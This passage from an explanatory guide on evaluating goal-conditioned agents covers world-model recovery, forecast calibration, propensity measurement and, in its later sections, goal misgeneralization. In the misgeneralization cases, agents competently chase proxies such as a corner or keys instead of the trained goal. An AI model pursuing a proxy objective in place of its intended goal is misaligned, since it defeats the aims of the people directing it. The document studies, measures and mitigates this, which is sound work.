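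Richens and colleagues tested simpler questions that compare a run of successes with a run of failures. For the door, ten openings in a row have a probability of 0.60%, five failures in a row 1.02%, and six failures 0.41%. A perfect agent therefore prefers five failures to ten openings, but ten openings to six failures. Using the midpoint between five and six, solving p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^5.5 gives an estimate of about 0.60 for the probability that the door opens.

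The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents moved randomly for between 500 and 10,000 steps, estimated these probabilities from that experience, and planned with their estimates. The method used only the agents' choices. The table gives the average error over ten agents for each amount of experience.

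| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped mainly when the agents had more experience, and hardly at all beyond depth 100. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If the true probability is 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, close to the error in the table.

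At every depth and with every amount of experience, all these agents failed completely at some goals that the best agent could achieve. This broke the theorem's assumption, so its guarantee did not apply to them. The estimates were still fairly accurate when the agents' average failure rate on deep goals was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this. It proves that good average performance is enough to recover the probabilities if the evaluator repeats a question with several thresholds, as with k above, but not if the evaluator asks only a single either-or question.

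The agents in the experiment were built with explicit models, so the experiment shows that the questions can recover a model already known to be there. It is weaker evidence about agents that learn by trial and reward. The chance of 100 openings in a row is also less than 1 in 10²², so an agent that learned only from its own successes would never have experienced such a run. The questions about at most k openings are more realistic, because the best agent can always achieve one of the two alternatives at least half the time.

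### The guarantee assumes competence

The theorem applies only to agents that are competent at the goals in the questions. An evaluator who has never tested the agent on such goals can't use the theorem to show that the agent understands them. For example, an evaluator using the method would conclude that the door never opens if the agent steps left out of habit, and that it always opens if the agent always steps right.

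Some quick checks can expose such an agent. The evaluator can swap the first steps, so that stepping right is now paired with "at most k", and see whether the agent's choices swap too. The answers should also switch only once as k rises. With 25 questions, an agent that chose at random would produce such a pattern less than one time in a million. An agent that treats every door as a coin toss would pass both checks, so the evaluator should also use several doors with different known probabilities and see whether the estimates match them. Finally, the evaluator can measure the agent's competence directly by letting it finish some of the episodes.

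Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that we shouldn't expect competence at every goal. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a non-optimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify transitions one at a time. Their questions compare exactly r successes with exactly r + 1, which divides the range of probabilities more evenly. With five pushes at the 60% door, a perfect agent's choices give an estimate of 3.5/6, or 0.58. In their experiment with goals of depth 100, their error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier bound.

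To certify a transition, the evaluator needs its true probability or a good estimate of it. An evaluator testing what the agent has learned needs the right answer anyway, though this requirement would defeat the purpose if the evaluator wanted to learn about the door itself. Lu and colleagues report much smaller errors for certified transitions than for others. Part of this difference comes from their method, which certifies a transition only if its true probability fits the agent's choices.

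Their maze test is more informative. The agent took nearly optimal routes to a key and a door at certified transitions, but when a pen and paper were at uncertified ones, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This agent also planned with an explicit model.

A poor result doesn't show what the agent lacks. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent fails at a set of goals, there is always some other environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An agent that avoids a working door may have learned that the door sticks, or it may know that the door works but plan badly. In the second case, retraining the output layer or reading the activations might uncover knowledge that choices between goals don't reveal.

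*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state. The failure rate must then be below 0.5, because an agent that knows nothing about the door can achieve 0.5 by tossing a coin between the two alternatives and pursuing its choice perfectly. The proof also shows that an agent that moves at random after the first step will eventually complete all its pushes and has the best possible chance of success. The questions therefore test whether the agent has learned one probability and can compare the alternatives, but not whether it can find its way to the door. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

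### Read the value as a forecast

If the agent has a value function and the evaluator can read its output, the evaluator can learn how likely the agent thinks success is more directly than by observing its choices. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the episode ends at success or failure, and later rewards are not discounted. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) explains that the true value of a state is then the probability of reaching the goal from it. The network's V(s, g) estimates this probability. Even a one-step goal is informative. If the goal is to be through the door at the next step, the value of pushing is the agent's estimate of how often the door opens.

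Most value functions discount later rewards, so a value depends on both the chance of success and the speed of arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the reward convention used for the grid worlds, a value of 0.43 can mean certain arrival in nine steps or a 43% chance of arriving at the next step. The evaluator should therefore compare the value with the average discounted reward instead of the success rate. If the agent loses one point for each step it spends away from the goal, as the robot arm does, the value predicts the number of those steps.

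A forecast is *calibrated* if goals with a forecast of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. To check this, an evaluator can:

1. choose a varied set of starting states and goals, and record V(s, g) for each pair before running the agent
2. run the agent on every pair, using the same definition of success as in training
3. group the episodes by forecast, for example from 0 to 10% and from 10% to 20%
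4. compare the average forecast in each group with the share of successes

Forecasts for familiar and held-out goals need separate checks. Suppose the agent's forecasts average 85% for both 100 familiar goals and 100 goals in a room left out of training, but it reaches 83 of the familiar goals and only 30 of the new ones. Chance can easily shift the result for 100 episodes by 7 points, so the familiar forecasts, which are off by 2, look sound. The forecasts for the new room are far too high, and combining the groups would hide how much worse they are.

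Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If an agent always reaches half its goals and never reaches the others, a forecast of 50% for every goal is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which goals the agent will reach. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), is 0.25 for this constant forecast and 0 for a forecast that is always right. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) extends the score to forecasts that change during an episode, and applies it to robot policies that take camera images and language instructions.

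There seems to be no published test of whether a goal-conditioned agent's own V(s, g) is calibrated, although one may exist under another name. The closest experiments test separate predictors of an agent's success. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) forecasts whether a policy will meet a target set by the user. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 0.013 in the game StarCraft 2 and 0.004 in another environment. *EGT* (2026) forecasts whether a simulated robot will complete a path. Across 650 runs, paths with low forecasts succeeded more often than predicted, while paths with a forecast of 100% succeeded 99.2% of the time. These results show that good forecasts are possible, but not that V(s, g) provides them.

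If V(s, g) is calibrated on familiar goals, it can help explain a failure. Suppose the maze agent repeatedly fails to reach the far corner even though V(s, g) forecasts a 90% chance of success. The value function is wrong about this case, perhaps because the pairing of start and goal is new, the time limit is stricter than in training, or a door has been locked since. The mismatch is a reason to check the command and the environment before concluding that the agent lacks the ability.

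If the forecast was 5%, the failure was expected. The agent may have learned that it can't get through the door, or the network may have produced a low value because the goal was unfamiliar. A low forecast can also cause failure if the agent chooses actions by their values, because when every route has a value near zero, the agent has little reason to prefer the right one. If the agent arrives reliably when given a series of nearer goals, the forecast underestimated what it could do.

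## Find out what the agent does when the input leaves the aim open

In the tests so far, the evaluator picked each command, usually to bring out the agent's best performance. Such tests reveal little about propensity, because the command determines much of what the agent does. If we send the maze agent to the coin's cell and it collects the coin, we learn that it can collect coins, but not whether it would pick one up on the way to the exit.

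The evaluator can learn more by sampling commands that people give in actual use, leaving the command out, or building situations where the intended goal is in a different place from something that usually accompanies it.

### Sample the commands that people give

Suppose two warehouses run identical copies of a robot. Its command is a target return, the number of crates to deliver in an hour.

| Target | Crates delivered | Hours with a collision | Share of hours in warehouse A | Share of hours in warehouse B |
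|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| 20 | 20 | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| 30 | 28 | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Both robots have the same best score, 28 crates. But the robot in warehouse A collides in 4.7% of its hours (0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%) and the one in warehouse B in 15.2%. An evaluator who tested only the highest target would report 20% for both, and one who tested the three targets equally often would report 9% for both.

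Identical networks can have different propensities because the definition used here includes the commands an agent receives. The evaluator should therefore report the collision rate for each target. Each warehouse can then work out the average for its own orders and update it when they change.

The starting situations should come from the same records as the commands. If warehouse B sets a target of 30 only on busy days, testing that target in empty aisles will underestimate collisions.

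### Leave the command out

If training included blank commands, the evaluator can leave the input empty. For a return-conditioned agent that has learned its command perfectly, the Bayes formula already predicts the result. If we average its policy over all returns, weighting each by how often it occurred from that state, we get the behaviour policy back:

Σ P(R | s) · π(a | s, R) = β(a | s), summed over R

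Without a target, the agent acts as the recorded walkers did. At the maze junction, it turns right 40% of the time when the target is 1 and about 4.7% of the time when the target is 0. Since 15% of the walkers collected the coin, weighting the two rates by 15% and 85% gives 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 4.7%, or about 10%, which is the share of walkers who turned right.

Commanding an average value is a different test, because the average may not be a value the agent could have achieved or seen. If half the recorded episodes earned 0 and half earned 100, the average return is 50, which never occurred. Similarly, the midpoint between two goal cells may be inside a wall. Averaging the agent's behaviour over many commands is safer than averaging the commands. The evaluator should also vary the earlier part of the episode, since it can act as a command, as it did for the chess model that played weakly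 after random openings.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested maze agents that have no goal input. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second. The researchers then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object they reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Training had given the agents no reason to choose consistently between most of these objects.

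To check for consistency, they gave each object a score for each agent and predicted

P(A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent would choose the first object over the second 73% of the time and over the third 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly stable preferences that nobody had specified. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so an evaluator who knows only the last stage may misjudge what an agent will pursue. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so some of an individual agent's preferences may be due to chance.

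### Separate the goal from its proxy

A *proxy* is something that accompanied the goal in training, such as the place where the reward always was. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a proxy instead of the goal that training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations in trained agents, using modified video games:

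- In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end.
- In a maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.
- In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
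- In a game that rewarded only opening chests, training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

Their formal definition requires low reward together with behaviour that looks goal-directed. They measured goal-directedness by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, either that it was heading for a particular square or that it was following an arbitrary rule for each position. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was about 7%. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

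*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that an agent can be optimal in training and still capably pursue the wrong objective later. This can happen when two objectives have the same best policies throughout training but very different ones elsewhere.

### How often training must separate them

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when training rarely separates the true goal from the proxy. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the true goal. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every perfect way to pursue the proxy is also perfect for the true goal, so training there never discourages the proxy.

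| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

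(A few levels don't fit this classification, for example when walls block the way to the cheese.)

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Training rewarded only the true goal, and the test used distinguishing levels.

A small share of distinguishing levels can fail because it barely affects the average return. Suppose 1% of levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always ignores the cheese in those levels loses at most 0.01 from its average return. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this agent.

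*Regret* is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. A corner-seeking agent has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. *Minimax regret* training has an adversary choose the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent to reduce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will be within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole level, and the method needs a reward that is correct even in rare levels.

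A program approximated this by storing 4,096 levels, estimating the agent's regret in each and training the agent mainly on those with the highest estimates. One version can replay only levels found by random sampling. The other also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall.

With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, goal misgeneralization persisted until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to greatly reduce it in CoinRun, so no single threshold applies everywhere. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods avoided it at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The version that alters levels did well in all three environments at every share above zero, even 0.001%, if it was given the best possible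 return for each level.

Outside simple mazes, the best possible return is rarely known during training, so the more realistic versions estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. This estimate was often too low in Keys and Chests, where an agent seldom does well by chance in levels with few chests. The regret then looked small, and the version that alters levels did worse than ordinary training. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the methods worked only if the alterations could create some. Maps of the results also showed that an agent could reach the cheese in most places but fail in a few.

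### Why a competent wrong choice is not a simple lack of ability

Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked whether return was low in the distinguishing levels because the mazes were too hard. They also scored the agents on the proxy, for example by giving a point for reaching the corner, although training had never rewarded this. As the share of distinguishing levels in training fell, the true return fell and the proxy return rose. The agents also did well in non-distinguishing levels.

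The agents that ignored the cheese still reached the corner. The walls differed from level to level, so they couldn't have memorised a route. They therefore had the navigation skills for the task, and their return was low because of what they pursued.

However, the agent may lack a narrower ability, such as recognising the cheese when it isn't in the corner. In CoinRun, the network that estimated future reward gave about the same value whether or not the coin was visible. The evaluator can look for this ability with the probes and light retraining described earlier. If the true and proxy returns are both low, the agent may lack the skill or be pursuing a proxy nobody has thought of.

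The distinction also affects what to try next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving an agent a better model of its environment can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, an evaluator who tried to correct a corner-seeking agent by giving it more planning could make it reach the corner faster.

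### Whether a goal input removes the ambiguity

Giving the agent the cheese's coordinates as a command can avoid the problem only if the commanded cell varied in training. Otherwise, the network could have done well without using the input. If the commands covered the whole maze, an agent that always ran to the corner would have failed at nearly all of them, so training would have discouraged that behavior. The input helps because it makes it easy to vary the goal in this way.

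Even a well-trained goal input can leave part of the aim open. If the command is a picture of a yellow line and the room contains a yellow gem and a red line, the agent could reasonably go to either. Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, while Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape, so the evaluator can't assume which feature an agent will follow. Words can name the feature that matters, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention Starace's (2023) work on using worded task descriptions to steer agents towards the intended goal. Coordinates avoid the choice between colour and shape, but they don't specify whether the agent should stop for keys on the way.

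Some agents also set their own intermediate targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how such an agent can be competent at reaching its targets and still choose invalid ones. The agent may therefore pursue a wrong target even when the evaluator's command is clear, so a test should record both the command and the target where possible.

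### Measure a tendency that can be too strong or too weak

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built their 2026 framework to put propensities on a scale. Each test item has an *ideal band*, the range of propensity levels that lead to success, on a scale from −3 to +3. For an agent with propensity θ and an item with a band from l to u,

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The slope a controls how sharply success falls off at the limits of the band, and is steeper for narrow bands. The factor A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band, and the probability is about 0.5 at either limit. If u is infinite, only the lower limit matters, and the formula becomes a standard model of capability.

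The item with the three money offers has a risk-aversion band from −3 to 1, with reckless agents below it and overcautious ones above. Without a system prompt (standing instructions given before the questions), the language model GPT-4o scored −1.34 and Llama 3.2 scored −2.79. With a basic slope of 1, the formula predicts success about 99% of the time for GPT-4o and 63% for Llama 3.2.

To estimate θ, they gave each model about 250 easy questions and chose the value that made the model's right and wrong answers most likely. The questions were easy so that failures would reflect the propensity instead of a lack of ability. They tested twelve language models without a system prompt and with seven prompts that asked for different strengths of the propensity. For most models and propensities, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9. For introversion, it was 0.60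 for GPT-4o and only 0.12 for Nemo, so a prompt doesn't always change a propensity as requested.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that capabilities and propensities together predict success better than either alone, though their main comparisons are with capabilities alone. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using ratings of what the question demands. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On questions where the right response was sometimes to admit that the text gave no answer, adding propensity ratings raised the score from 0.673 to 0.693 for neutrally prompted models. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it hadn't seen, but only 0.0015, well within chance, when training had included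 questions from all six.

The bands are also approximate. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities. One language model wrote items for particular bands, and another estimated each item's band without seeing the intended one. The estimated band matched the intended one exactly on 30.5% of items, and both of its limits were within one level of the intended limits on 83.2%.

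### Adapt the framework to agents without language

The ideal band and the method for estimating θ don't depend on language, so they also work for agents that accept only a goal or a target return. The written questions, the prompts used to request a tendency and the ratings by language models can't be used with these agents, so the evaluator has to build situations that serve the same purposes.

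Suppose an evaluator suspects that the maze agent prefers left-hand corridors. The evaluator sends it to the same cell every time, and both corridors lead there, but the left-hand route is k steps longer. An agent with no preference goes right as soon as k is 1. If this agent keeps going left until k reaches 6, its preference is worth about five steps. The band is narrow at k = 2, because even a mild preference for the left makes the agent take the longer route, and wider at k = 20, where it would take a much stronger preference. The evaluator can calculate these bands from the map, without a language model's ratings.

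Varying the command may have no effect on such a preference, since neither a cell nor a target return contains any information about corridors. The evaluator can still measure the preference under the commands the agent receives in use.

It is an open question whether propensities improve predictions for these agents. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested only language models, though they expect propensities to matter more for agents that act over many steps. An evaluator could test this on the maze agent by predicting its success in new mazes, first from the length of the shortest route alone, and then from that length and the agent's measured preference for the left.
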